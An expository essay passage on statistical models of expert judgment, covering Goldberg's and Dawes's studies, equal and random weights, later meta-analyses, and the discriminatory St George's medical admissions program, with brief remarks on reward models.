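Goldberg also averaged the 29 ratings of each profile and fitted a model to the averages. The averages had a validity of .35, well above the typical psychologist's .28, but the model fitted to them had a validity of only .33.

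| | Typical psychologist | Composite judge |
|---|---|---|
| *G*, match between weights | .68 | .72 |
| *Re*, predictability of the diagnosis | .46 | .46 |
| *Rs*, predictability of the judge | .77 | .89 |
| *C*, agreement of the remainders | .08 | .13 |
| Validity of the ratings | .28 | .35 |
| Validity of the model | .31 | .33 |
| Gained by consistency | .07 | .04 |
| Lost with the remainder | .05 | .05 |

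The last two rows, calculated from the equation, show that modelling the composite judge loses about as much validity as modelling one psychologist but gains only half as much. The gain is smaller because averaging had already removed most of the noise, as the rise in *Rs* from .77 to .89 indicates. One person's remainder is mostly noise with a little valid judgment mixed in. Averaging shrinks the noise and keeps whatever the psychologists had in common, so the composite's remainder is smaller but its *C* is higher. These two changes roughly offset each other, which is why the loss is about the same.

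An *Rs* of .89 means that the weighted sum leaves about a fifth of the variation in the averaged ratings unexplained. Little of this can be noise, since the ratings are averaged over 29 people. Most of it presumably comes from a shared way of reading patterns in the profiles, and the *C* of .13 suggests that this skill was real but slight. The psychologists were not entirely wrong about patterns, but each applied the skill so erratically that its benefit showed only in the averaged ratings.

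It is more certain that modelling failed to improve on the composite judge than that the composite judge was better than its model. Over all 861 patients, the composite judge led by less than .02. It led in four of the seven groups, by .107, .058, .006 and .001. The model led in the other three, by .108, .016 and .003, and its largest lead came from a group of only 42 patients.

Averaging and modelling both remove noise, but averaging also dilutes each psychologist's peculiar weights, which a model of that psychologist applies with perfect consistency. This is why the composite judge, at .35, beat the typical model, at .31. The rise in validity from .28 for the typical psychologist to .35 for the composite implies that pairs of psychologists' ratings correlated at about .63 on average. At that level of agreement, the average of two psychologists' ratings should have a validity of about .31.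 A second opinion would therefore have helped a typical psychologist about as much as a model did.

But a second opinion takes as much expert time for the thousandth patient as for the first. The 29 psychologists made almost 25,000 judgments to produce the composite ratings. An analyst needs an expert's judgments only to fit the model, and Goldberg points out that the expert is then free to do something else. He suggests using the composite judge when accuracy matters most, and a model of the composite when experts' time is scarce.

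The best model of a single psychologist reached .43, far above the composite judge, and came from the psychologist who ranked third in accuracy. Goldberg looked for a way to identify such a person without using the diagnoses but did not find one. The most predictable psychologists were no more accurate than the others. Those who agreed closely with the group had models about as good as the composite judge. Those who agreed less had models that were either much better or much worse, and no one could have told which from the ratings alone.

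### The error that all 29 shared

Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Cronbach and Gleser. They expected a model to reduce fluctuations in a judge's standards and the quirks of individual judges, but to keep any misconceptions the judges shared.

Goldberg's figures allow an estimate of each kind of error. Fitting a model to one psychologist removes the fluctuations and raises validity from .28 to .31. Fitting it to all 29 also dilutes the quirks and raises validity to .33. The best weighted sum of the same 11 scores had a validity of .46. The remaining gap of .13, more than twice the .05 gained in the first two steps, is due to weights that the psychologists as a group got wrong.

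The .46 is slightly flattering, because the weights behind it come from the same patients on whom Goldberg tested them. But a formula from his earlier work, which just adds three of the MMPI scores and subtracts two others, reached .44. More psychologists of the same kind would not have closed the gap, because averaging and modelling both leave *G* below 1 when everybody leans the same way. (Dawes went on to ask whether a judge's weights are worth having at all, by replacing them with equal or random ones.)

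Nobody could have detected this gap without the diagnoses. An analyst with only the ratings can calculate *Rs*, but *G*, *Re* and *C* all require the criterion.

### Loan officers and lopsided numbers

In 1979 Dawes knew of only one published exception to the success of judgmental bootstrapping. Libby (1976) had asked 43 loan officers, 16 from small banks in Illinois and 27 from large ones in Philadelphia, to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. Half of the firms did. For each firm, the officers saw five financial ratios they had requested. On average they classified 44.4 firms correctly (74%), while their models classified 43.3 correctly (72%). The difference was statistically significant, and 77% of the officers beat their models. One possible reason was that the officers were highly skilled and were predicting a definite outcome.

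Goldberg found another explanation when he reanalyzed the data that same year. Many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, with a few firms far out at one end. An extreme value can dominate a weighted sum even if a loan officer would treat it as merely high. After Goldberg rescaled the ratios to make their distributions less lopsided and refitted the models, 72% of the models beat their officers.

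The reversal means that a "model of the judge" depends partly on the analyst's choices. Both analyses used the same officers' verdicts and the same outcomes for the firms, and differed only in how the cues were scaled. A good analyst might have noticed the problem without knowing which firms failed, by checking which version better reproduced the officers' verdicts. But Goldberg chose his rescaling after Libby's result was known, so his 72% is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would have been. Together, the two analyses suggest that skilled officers and their models predicted failure about equally well.

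### Gains across many kinds of judgment

Camerer reviewed the studies available in 1981 and concluded that bootstrapping works well across different types of tasks. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered 78 papers from 1954 to 2006, covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. The judges' validity averaged .55, and *G* · *Re*, the estimated validity of their models, averaged .64.

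Both figures are far higher than Goldberg's, mainly because the criteria were easier to predict. *Re* averaged .79, compared with .46 for the psychiatric diagnoses. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises. Students might learn over many trials to predict a number from two or three others, and the experimenter often produced the right answers by adding random error to a weighted sum of those numbers. In such a task the judge can find no valid pattern beyond the sum, so *C* is zero apart from chance and, by the equation, the model is almost certain to predict better than the judge. The average gain was .10 in the laboratory and .06 in field studies.

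The gain also depended on where the cues came from. Models added .10 on average when the researchers gave the judges a list of values, but .05 when the judges had to work out the values themselves and often decide what to look for. *C* averaged .03 in the first kind of task and .13 in the second. Karelaia and Hogarth think that judges in the second kind used information that the researchers had not included in their formulas. People who compare two chatbot answers are in a similar position, since they read the text and get no list of scores. A model given the same text might recover some of the information that a short list of cues would miss.

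Experience made an even larger difference. The average gain was .11 for novices, .05 for people with some training and .01 for experts. Experts had the highest *C*, at .17, which may be because experience teaches people things a weighted sum cannot express, or because experts notice cues that researchers do not measure. Models helped more when the criterion was more predictable and the judges were less consistent, as the equation implies and Camerer had found.

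Karelaia and Hogarth estimated these gains from published values of *G* and *Re*, and they note that only a test on new cases can really establish a model's validity. Goldberg ran such tests, but Karelaia and Hogarth could not run them on the studies they collected.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, excluded every study in which the judges received feedback or could learn during the task, to stay closer to ordinary working conditions. That left 35 studies with 52 tasks and 1,110 models of judges. The models outperformed the judges in 42 tasks, and the average gain was .07. Novices' models gained .12 and experts' models gained .03, which was also the gain for Goldberg's psychologists.

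Gains on individual tasks varied widely around the average. At the University of Illinois, 98 graduate students in psychology predicted other students' first-year grades from ten measures of background, aptitude and personality. The model of each graduate student predicted better than that student did, and the average gain was .17. At the other extreme, four weather forecasters' predictions of the next day's temperature correlated at .96 with the actual temperature, and models of the forecasters gained nothing because there was hardly any error to remove.

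In some of the tasks, people clearly beat their models. Ten clinicians estimated patients' IQ scores from Rorschach inkblot tests, and their models did worse by .14 and .17 in two comparisons. With only 30 patients and ten cues, the models' weights cannot have been very reliable. But 16 insurance agency managers, who had judged far more files, also beat their models, by .08, when they predicted how well life insurance salesmen would do.

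An earlier analysis suggested a much larger benefit, partly because it compared a corrected figure for the models with an uncorrected one for the judges. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, corrected for measurement error, which makes both judges and models look less accurate than they are, and the average gain rose from .07 to .23. The .23 is the models' corrected validity of .62 minus the judges' uncorrected validity of .39. With the judges' corrected validity, .45, the gain is .17. Even .17 assumes that nothing is measured with error, so an employer or hospital that introduced a model should expect a gain nearer .07.

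Kaufmann and Wittmann also compared the gains for different kinds of criterion. The gain averaged .08 over 33 tasks with an objective criterion, such as a bankruptcy or a temperature, .07 over 15 tasks with a test score, and .03 over four tasks with a subjective criterion, such as another doctor's opinion. They had not expected larger gains for objective criteria, because judges should get quicker and clearer feedback in their work when outcomes are objective, and so have less to gain from a model.

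The difference would matter for any model that people can check only against further opinions if it were real, but the evidence for it is very thin. The four subjective tasks involved 76 judges, 40 of whom were general practitioners in a single study who decided whether to prescribe antidepressants to 20 hypothetical patients. The models of these doctors did .05 worse than the doctors themselves. The other three tasks average a gain of about .12, which is higher than the figure for objective criteria.

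## Dawes's admissions study and the success of equal and random weights

A model of a judge could beat the judge because it applies the judge's expertise more consistently. Or almost any consistent weighting of sensible cues may beat an overall impression, in which case the judge's own weights contribute nothing. Goldberg's comparison of psychologists with their models fits both explanations. Robyn Dawes at first favored the first explanation but changed his mind after trying random weights.

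### The Oregon committee

Dawes studied 111 graduate students whom the University of Oregon's psychology department had admitted between 1964 and 1967. In the spring of 1969, the faculty rated them on a scale from 5 (outstanding) to 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty). Faculty members rated only the students they felt comfortable rating, so the number of ratings per student ranged from 1 to 20 and averaged between 5 and 6. The raters agreed fairly well, since differences between students accounted for 67% of the variation in the ratings. Dawes defended the ratings as a criterion by arguing that faculty impressions largely determine what job, if any, a student gets after graduate school.

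The formula used three cues: the student's GRE score, undergraduate grade average, and the selectivity of the undergraduate college, scored from 1 to 6 using a published guide. Weights fitted to half of the students and tested on the other half had a validity of .38, compared with .19 for the admissions committee's average rating. When Dawes standardized the three cues and added them with equal weights, the sum had a validity of .48. With these validities, about 56 of every 100 students in the upper half of the committee's ratings would turn out above average, compared with 62 for the fitted weights and 66 for the equally weighted sum.

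Alpha Architect's *A case study of graduate admissions* (2013), which summarizes Dawes's 1971 report, gives a validity of .21 for college grades alone. The admissions committee, which also read transcripts and letters of recommendation, apparently predicted no better than grades did.

The committee's correlation of .19, though, comes from only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee changed its rating scale slightly from year to year. With so few students, the true value could plausibly be anywhere between about −.24 and .56, a range that includes the .48 for the plain sum.

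The committee had also already accepted all of the students. Dawes acknowledged that such studies cover only the people a department accepts, who differ from each other less than applicants do, and that this lowers every correlation. It probably lowers the committee's correlation most, because the committee's opinion decided who got in. If a committee's ratings have a validity of .38 among all applicants and the department admits the fifth with the highest ratings, their validity among the admitted students falls to about .19 (assuming bell-shaped distributions). The lower figure leaves out the hopeless applicants whom the committee rightly rejected. The validity of the plain sum falls less, because nobody selected the students on it directly.

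The Oregon study therefore can't show by itself that the committee was worse than the formula. The success of the plain sum was harder to dismiss, and Dawes found the same result in other data.

### Ten thousand sets of random weights

In 1971 Dawes, like Goldberg, thought that models of judges succeed because they keep a judge's valid principles and leave out the effects of headaches and other distractions. A year later, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) wrote, "I was wrong." He had kept wondering whether the weights needed to come from an expert at all, though the question seemed too absurd to check. One day, when he could think of nothing better for a research assistant to do, he asked him to check it.

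The researchers arranged every cue so that a higher value pointed to a higher outcome. For each cue, the computer drew a random number from a normal distribution centred on zero, dropped any minus sign, and used the result as the cue's weight. It scored all the cases with the same set of weights and correlated the scores with the outcomes. It repeated this 10,000 times for each set of data, and Dawes reported the average correlation. Weights drawn from a uniform distribution gave essentially the same results. The cues had to be standardized before weighting, which Dawes and Bernard Corrigan neglected to mention when they published the results in 1974.

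Dawes gives these validities for five studies:

| Prediction and judges | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases | Best weights for these cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 29 psychologists | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades, 80 Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
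| Illinois students' grades, 41 Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Oregon faculty ratings, admissions committee | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Values of ellipses, experimental subjects | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

The psychologists come from Goldberg's study. The Illinois judges predicted the first-year grades of 90 other graduate students from ten measures, and the Oregon students later judged the same 90. Kaufmann and Wittmann put the number of Illinois judges at 98. The ellipses come from Yntema and Torgerson's experiment, in which people learned to score shapes by size, elongation and grayness.

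Random weights did clearly better than the models of the Oregon students and the Oregon committee, about as well as the models of the psychologists and the Illinois students, and worse than the models of the people who scored ellipses. In 1972 Dawes wrote that random weights outperformed the experts' weights in his examples, which slightly overstates the results. By 1979 he wrote that the two did about equally well. The two rows on Illinois grades count as one piece of evidence for random and equal weights, because those formulas did not depend on the judges and so gave the same result in both rows.

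Even so, the table is evidence against the idea that a model succeeds by distilling a judge's policy. Replacing a judge with a model keeps the weights the same from case to case and sets them to the ones that judge tends to use. Random weights are just as consistent but don't depend on the judge's view of what matters most. If they predict as well as the model's weights, consistency is enough to explain the gain. Pooling the psychologists' opinions didn't help much either. The model that Goldberg fitted to the average ratings of all 29 had a validity of .33, compared with .34 for equal weights.

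The people who scored ellipses are an exception. They had repeatedly seen the correct value of every ellipse, so they had a chance to learn how much each feature mattered, and their models beat random weights by .05. In 1972, Dawes was reluctant to draw the full conclusion and was not ready to abandon "that beautiful Pythagorean idea" that a mathematical model captures the essence of a judge's expertise.

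The random formulas contained some human knowledge, because people chose the cues and decided whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. If the computer had also drawn the signs at random, the average validity would have been zero, because every set of weights would have been as likely as its exact opposite. Choosing the sign is easy for an aptitude test, but less so for some of the Illinois measures, such as how extraverted other students thought somebody was. In a model of a judge, the signs come from the judge's own predictions, so if the judge wrongly believes that extraverts get poor grades, the model will lower its prediction for every extravert. Such mistakes may be why some models of judges did worse than random weights.

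Equal weights beat the average random set for the same reason that the average of the judgments of Goldberg's psychologists beat the typical psychologist. Averaging thousands of random sets produces nearly equal weights, and an average of several valid predictors is more valid than the typical one because some of their errors cancel. For example, if two uncorrelated cues each have a validity of .30, their sum has a validity of .60/√2, or .42.

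Equal weights also beat regression on new cases for both the Illinois grades and the Oregon ratings, which is more surprising. Dawes attributes this to small samples. His rule of thumb is that fitted weights may need 15 or 20 cases per cue to predict new cases better than equal weights. The Illinois data had nine students per cue. Goldberg's data had 78 patients per cue, and regression beat equal weights by .46 to .34. The Oregon weights were fitted to about 18 students per cue, so regression should have done roughly as well as equal weights, and part of the .10 advantage for equal weights may be luck.

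### The flat maximum

Weights can be quite wrong without doing much harm. Suppose two standardized cues, *X* and *Y*, are uncorrelated. One analyst scores people by *X* + 2*Y* and another by 2*X* + *Y*, so they disagree by a factor of four about the relative importance of the cues. The covariance of their scores is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, and the variance of each analyst's scores is 1² + 2² = 5, so the correlation between the two sets of scores is 4/5, or .80.

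If 2*X* + *Y* is the best weighted sum and has a validity of .50, then *X* + 2*Y*, which correlates at .80 with it, still has a validity of .80 × .50, or .40. The plain sum *X* + *Y* correlates at .95 with the best one, so its validity is .47. This multiplication is the *G* · *Re* of the lens model equation. Dawes borrowed the term "flat maximum" from Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards to describe this pattern. A graph of validity against the choice of weights is nearly flat around its peak, so weights can differ somewhat from the best ones with little loss of validity.

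The choice of weights matters even less when the cues are positively correlated, as test scores and grades usually are among applicants. If *X* and *Y* correlate at .5, the two analysts' scores correlate at .93.

The results for the ellipses fit this reasoning. Yntema and Torgerson used every combination of the three features, so the features were uncorrelated. Their scoring rule treated all three alike, so equal weights were the best possible. For three uncorrelated cues, scores from weights drawn in Dawes's way correlate with the equal-weight scores at .87 on average. Multiplying .87 by the .97 for equal weights gives .84, the figure in Dawes's table. The random formulas did this well because three positive weights can't differ very much from equal weights.

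The scoring rule for the ellipses multiplied the features in pairs (size × elongation, and so on) and added the products, yet a weighted sum of the features correlated with it at .97. One reason Dawes gave in 1972 for results like this is that in most problems psychologists study, a higher value on one cue is better whatever the values of the other cues, though how much better may depend on them. When he and Leonard Rorer simulated rules of this kind on a computer, weighted sums approximated them closely.

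Measurement error also helps linear models. If students succeed only when their aptitude and diligence both exceed some threshold, a graph of perfect measurements would have a sharp corner separating successes from failures, which no weighted sum could reproduce. But if the aptitude test is unreliable, a student who scores just below the threshold may actually be above it, and is more worth admitting if their diligence is high. The best dividing line therefore curves, and it gets closer to a straight line as the measurements get worse. Errors in the criterion do less damage than one might expect, because they shrink all the ideal weights in the same proportion and so do not change how the cases rank.

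Dawes also saw a drawback in this flexibility. Because a weighted sum can fit almost anything, it will fit a judge's verdicts even if the judge reasons in a completely different way, so a good fit is poor evidence of how the judge thinks.

### When the weights do matter

The calculation with *X* and *Y* also shows when the method fails. If the best sum is 2*X* + *Y*, using 2*X* − *Y* instead lowers the correlation between the two from 1 to .60. With *X* − 2*Y* the correlation is zero, and the formula is worthless. A weight of the wrong size usually reduces accuracy only a little, but the wrong sign on an important cue can eliminate it.

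When cues are negatively correlated, poorly chosen weights can predict poorly even if every sign is right. If *X* and *Y* correlate at −.5, the correlation between *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* is only .50. At −.8 it is zero. People who are high on one cue are then mostly low on the other, so nearly everyone has about the same total, and their ranking depends on the weights. This is a practical problem for admissions because selection lowers the correlation between cues. If a department admits applicants with either excellent grades or excellent test scores and rejects those with neither, the two will seem opposed among its students.

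Something similar may explain why equal weights did comparatively poorly on Goldberg's patients, reaching .34 against .46 for the best weights. Patients are more likely to be psychotic if they score high on the schizophrenia and paranoia scales and low on the depression scale. But very disturbed people tend to score high on many scales. Reversing the depression score, so that a higher value indicates psychosis, therefore gives the formula a cue that tends to be low when the other two are high.

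Equal weighting also counts a useless cue as much as a good one. Dawes said in 1972 that he next wanted to find out when adding a cue does more harm than good. In a simple case, where one cue has a validity of .40 and a second is uncorrelated with it, adding the second with equal weight helps only if its own validity is above about .17. A committee that keeps adding weakly relevant items to a points system will eventually make its predictions less accurate.

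Finally, a weighted sum fails when the effect of one cue reverses depending on another. A drug that cures patients with a particular gene and harms those without it may have no effect on average, so a formula that only adds will give the drug a weight of about zero. Cues that are best at a middling value are easier to handle, since an analyst can replace the raw value with its distance from the ideal.

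These conditions affect whether reward models can tolerate imprecise weights as well as Dawes's formulas do. In Dawes's work, researchers chose the cues and set their signs by hand, which ruled out the most damaging mistakes in advance. A network trained on raw text has to learn from the raters' choices both which features matter and whether each should raise or lower the score.

### Reading biopsies, counting quarrels and choosing bullets

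Dawes and Corrigan concluded that good prediction requires only picking the right variables and adding them up. A study by Hillel Einhorn (1972) shows that experts can be better at the first than the second. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, at a time when it was usually fatal. They coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All of the patients later died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each had lived. The ratings had almost no correlation with survival time, and some of the correlations went in the wrong direction. But the features the doctors had coded did predict survival time when Einhorn combined them by regression.

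The features the doctors coded in the tissue helped predict how long patients would live, but the doctors' overall ratings did not. However, Einhorn had asked them to rate how severe the disease was, which isn't quite the same as predicting survival. His regression also used known survival times, so it is evidence for fitted weights, not equal ones. A model of the doctors' overall ratings would probably have been useless too, because applying weights consistently doesn't help if the weights have no validity. Rubrics that ask graders to score an AI's answer point by point are likewise based on the hope that people's judgments of individual features will be useful even when their overall impressions are not.

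Knowing what to look at can be enough even with a very crude formula. A doctor once asked Dawes in a bar whether he could predict how well the doctor and his wife got along. Dawes thought of subtracting a couple's rate of arguments from their rate of lovemaking. In data on 42 couples from Missouri, only 2 of the 30 happy couples argued more often than they made love, and all 12 unhappy couples did. Among 27 people in Oregon, the difference correlated at .40 with ratings of marital happiness, although neither rate was a statistically significant predictor alone. A Texas study of 28 couples found .81, but there people rated their happiness after keeping count, and the counting may have affected the ratings. (One of them decided to get a divorce after seeing the figures.)

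Equal weights are also useful when there is no outcome to predict and people want different things. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they believed were better at stopping an attacker. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said the bullets caused far worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each of these mattered, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. The bullet with the highest score had more stopping power than the old one and was less of a danger to bystanders. It was also less likely to injure people than either the old bullet or the one the police had asked for, and the city council accepted it.

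The weights may have contributed little to the result. Dawes points out that all but eight bullets were plainly worse than some other bullet, so any sensible weights would have picked one of those eight. Most of the benefit came from separating what a bullet does from what the city wanted.

### Psychologists hiring managers

Dawes's table reported only the average of the random formulas and relied mostly on students' grades and psychiatric diagnoses. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the exercise with real hiring assessments of 847 candidates for management jobs at a financial services company and a food retailer. An international consulting firm had supplied the assessors, who were psychologists with doctorates and training in this kind of work. (The firm stays anonymous because, as Yu and Kuncel explain in a footnote, the results do not flatter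 it.)

The assessors used interviews, group discussions, tests and a simulated in-tray to rate each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership, judgment and motivation. They then gave an overall rating of how well each candidate suited the job. The criterion was a supervisor's later rating of job performance.

Yu and Kuncel drew seven weights at random between 0 and 0.5, applied them to every candidate, and repeated this 10,000 times. They also simulated a completely erratic judge by drawing seven new weights for each candidate.

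| | Financial company, 1994–97 | Food retailer, 1980–88 | Food retailer, 1989–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 231 | 195 | 421 |
| Assessors' overall ratings | .17 | .16 | .13 |
| Random weights, same for everyone: average | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| Random weights, same for everyone: range | .10 to .22 | .20 to .40 | .15 to .29 |
| New random weights for each candidate: average | .09 | .16 | .12 |
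| Equal weights | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Best weights for these candidates | .25 | .40 | .30 |

At the food retailer, all 10,000 fixed sets of random weights beat the psychologists in both periods. At the financial company, 77% did, but the average advantage was only .01, which is too small to mean anything with 231 candidates. These percentages measure how much the result depends on the weights, but not how much it depends on who happened to apply, because all 10,000 sets use the same candidates.

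At the food retailer, the psychologists beat the simulated judge who changed weights for every candidate in 92% of the runs for the earlier period and 78% for the later one, but their validities were close to that judge's average. Badly chosen positive weights alone can't explain such a poor result, because even the worst fixed set of them did better than the psychologists. The psychologists must have been inconsistent, counted some good quality against candidates, or relied on something beyond the seven ratings that made their predictions worse. Yu and Kuncel think inconsistency is the main cause. The comparison with the simulated judge doesn't quite prove this, because the total of that judge's seven weights also changed from candidate to candidate, making the judge sometimes generous and sometimes harsh overall, and real assessors may be inconsistent in other ways.

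The assessors may also have differed from each other in how they weighted the seven qualities or how strict they were. Each had seen too few candidates for Yu and Kuncel to estimate individual validities, so each figure for the experts pools between 23 and 30 assessors. Some of the apparent inconsistency may therefore be stable disagreement between assessors. Such disagreement would still make a candidate's result depend partly on which psychologist assessed them.

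At the food retailer, equal weights beat about two-thirds of the random sets, yet their validity is slightly below the random average in both periods. These findings are hard to reconcile, so differences of .01 or .02 between the formulas deserve little trust. The gap between the formulas and the psychologists at the retailer is about ten times as large. The psychologists may also have had information about the candidates beyond the seven ratings, which should have helped them.

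Yu and Kuncel would keep the assessors, partly because candidates and managers dislike decisions made by formula alone. They suggest, among other things, letting assessors choose their own weights in advance and having a computer apply them, or averaging the ratings of several assessors.

### Dawes and his critics

William Remus and Lawrence Jenicke objected in 1978 that correlations do not reflect how serious different mistakes are. Turning away a good student may be worse than admitting a mediocre one, and calling a psychotic patient neurotic may be worse than the reverse. Dawes answered that a graduate school has a fixed number of places to fill with the best applicants, so it needs a good ranking, and a correlation measures how good a ranking is. For the patients, he complained that his critics had not named any weighting of the two mistakes under which the clinicians would do better.

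His answer works well for admissions, although a correlation reflects the whole list of applicants and a school that admits 5 in 100 cares mainly about the top. It works less well for diagnosis. In the studies of blood clots in the lung, whether a rule or a doctor does better can depend on how many extra tests are acceptable to avoid missing one clot. This trade-off is not in itself an argument for clinical judgment, because a hospital that fears missed cases can lower the cut-off on the formula's scores.

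Others told Dawes that he had studied the wrong judges. "Your research only proves that you used poor judges," said a university vice-president, who thought that better ones would do better. Dawes had looked at individuals as well as averages. Equal weights beat 24 of Goldberg's 29 psychologists and all of the Illinois judges. Of the 43 loan officers who tried to predict bankruptcies, only 9 did better than a single number, the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities, and 3 did equally well. That ratio classified 80% of the firms correctly, and the officers averaged 74%. (It would be fairer to the officers if somebody had picked the ratio before seeing which firms failed.)

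This was a strong reply in 1979, when critics had had 25 years to produce the better judges they had in mind. Later evidence slightly supports the vice-president's view. Two of Dawes's five groups of judges were graduate students, and Karelaia and Hogarth found that models help novices far more than experts.

A dean doubted that the Oregon results mattered, since the formula's validity was only about .4 and the committee's about .2. "Twice nothing is nothing," he wrote. Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variation in students' success is better than explaining 4%, and asked why anyone should assume that the other 84% is predictable. The applicants are about 20 years old and uniformly bright. How they fare will depend partly on whom they fall in love with, whether their research group falls apart, and whether an early success brings them into contact with outstanding colleagues. A formula's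 validity coefficient shows how poorly it predicts. Admissions committees rarely calculate one for themselves, so their members can continue to overestimate how well they predict.

They also receive misleading feedback. Students a committee admits may do well because the programme is good, and the committee will credit its own judgment. Dawes compares this to a waiter who decides that certain customers are poor tippers, neglects them, and gets the small tip he expected.

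Few organizations followed Dawes's advice. He knew of four universities that used a weighted sum in admissions, and all four used it only to shorten the list of applicants before people made the final choice. A Veterans Administration hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, although nobody had found a clinician who made fewer. Years later, *Science of Political Science Graduate Admissions* described how researchers at Harvard, citing Dawes, set out to combine statistical methods with qualitative information in their own department's admissions.

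Many people's real objection to statistical prediction is ethical. At a Renaissance fair in Los Angeles, Dawes overheard a young woman complain that it was "horribly unfair" for a psychology department to reject her on the basis of numbers, without an interview, because they couldn't tell what she was like. Dawes agreed that they couldn't, but said they would not have learned that from an interview either. A grade average sums up three and a half years of work under many teachers. He thought it was conceited, and therefore unethical, to believe that half an hour of conversation gives a fairer picture, when all the evidence suggested otherwise. If a committee admits somebody with a low score because of a special talent, it also has to reject somebody with a higher score, who may have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

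This is a good argument against a committee that weighs the same facts badly, but it does not show that the facts themselves are fair. Dawes's own formula gave applicants points for having attended a selective college, which penalizes a student who went to a cheap one near home. Woo et al. (2022), in a review of the evidence on graduate admissions, mention studies outside psychology in which the GRE did not strongly predict success, and a test that predicts little should not decide who gets in. Committee members can hold an applicant's college or mediocre test score against them without admitting it, even to themselves. A formula puts the penalty in writing, so the young woman at the fair could at least have asked to see it.

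## Models of officials' decisions in London medical admissions and New York bail

St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a model of its selectors' decisions to choose which applicants to interview, whereas Dawes fitted his models to old files and no applicant's place depended on them.

The school had about 2,000 applicants a year in the 1980s. It rejected three-quarters of them on the written application alone and offered places to about 70% of those it interviewed, so most rejections came at the first reading of the form. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, was one of the readers. In the 1970s he studied how he and his colleagues screened applications and began writing a program to do the same. He wanted to save work and hoped to eliminate inconsistencies between readings.

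According to Lowry and Macpherson's (1988) British Medical Journal editorial, *A blot on the profession*, Franglen kept modifying the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90% to 95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. That year, both the program and the assessors scored the applicants. By 1982, the program was doing all of the initial selection. The AI Incident Database reprints the editorial.

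The application form didn't ask about race, so the program worked it out from the applicant's surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average, regardless of exam results. As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or origin. That is 3% of all applicants, but the school interviewed only about 500 people a year, so up to 12% of its interviews may have gone to people who would not have been interviewed without these penalties.

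Some staff became worried about the lack of diversity among successful applicants and reviewed the program. They found the rules about names and birthplaces, but Franglen assured them that the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke and the clinical pharmacologist Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the Race Relations Act.

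The commission published its report on 25 February 1988 and found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Within days a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures, according to *st georges medical school* in Hansard, the official record of debates. The commission could have served a legal notice on the school but decided not to. The school tried to contact people who might have suffered, and offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

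Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no new bias and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". Cronbach and Gleser had predicted this. But a program that accurately reproduces existing bias can still change who is penalized. Suppose that one assessor in three takes 45 points off for a foreign name and the other two take off nothing. A formula fitted to all three takes off 15 points every time. The average penalty is the same, but every applicant with a foreign name is now penalized, whereas only one in three was before.

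### More accurate and more discriminatory

Franglen's hope for consistency was a reasonable one, but removing noise can increase discrimination along with accuracy, as some simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose that each applicant's score is the sum of merit, group bias and noise, which are independent and have variances of 1, .1 and 1, respectively. The score then has a variance of 2.1. Its correlation with merit is 1/√2.1, or .69, and its correlation with group membership is √.1/√2.1, or .22.

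A perfectly consistent model of the selectors removes the noise from their scores and keeps the effects of merit and group. The variance of the score falls to 1.1, so its correlation with merit rises to 1/√1.1, or .95, and its correlation with group rises to √.1/√1.1, or .30.

This example assumes that the two groups are equally large and equally able, and that the school interviews the top quarter of applicants. A bias with a variance of .1 adds .32 to the score of everyone in one group and subtracts .32 from the score of everyone in the other. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the school also removed the bias.

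| | Selectors | Consistent model of the selectors | Same model without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with merit | .69 | .95 | 1.00 |
| Correlation with group | .22 | .30 | 0 |
| Favoured group interviewed | 32% | 35% | 25% |
| Other group interviewed | 18% | 15% | 25% |
| Average merit of those interviewed (standard deviations above the mean) | 0.88 | 1.21 | 1.27 |

The penalty is the same size in the first two columns, but it decides the result more often when selectors are free of noise. Random errors in noisy selectors' judgments sometimes get a penalized applicant accepted or a favoured one rejected. Removing the noise makes these reversals rarer, and the gap between the groups grows from 14 percentage points to 20.

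A school that looked only at the quality of its interviewees would have little reason to remove the bias as well as the noise (last column). Removing the noise raises the interviewees' average merit by a third of a standard deviation. Removing the bias too adds only another .06 standard deviations, but it raises the penalized group's interview rate from 15% to 25%.

The selectors in this example are far more erratic than the panel at St George's seems to have been. The program's gradings had a correlation of .90 to .95 with the panel's. If the program captured everything but the panel's noise, that noise made up only 10% to 19% of the variation in the panel's gradings. With the same merit and bias as before, removing that much noise raises the correlation with group from .27–.29 to .30. So the program probably discriminated only slightly more than the panel had, and Lowry and Macpherson were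 mostly right about the source of the discrimination.

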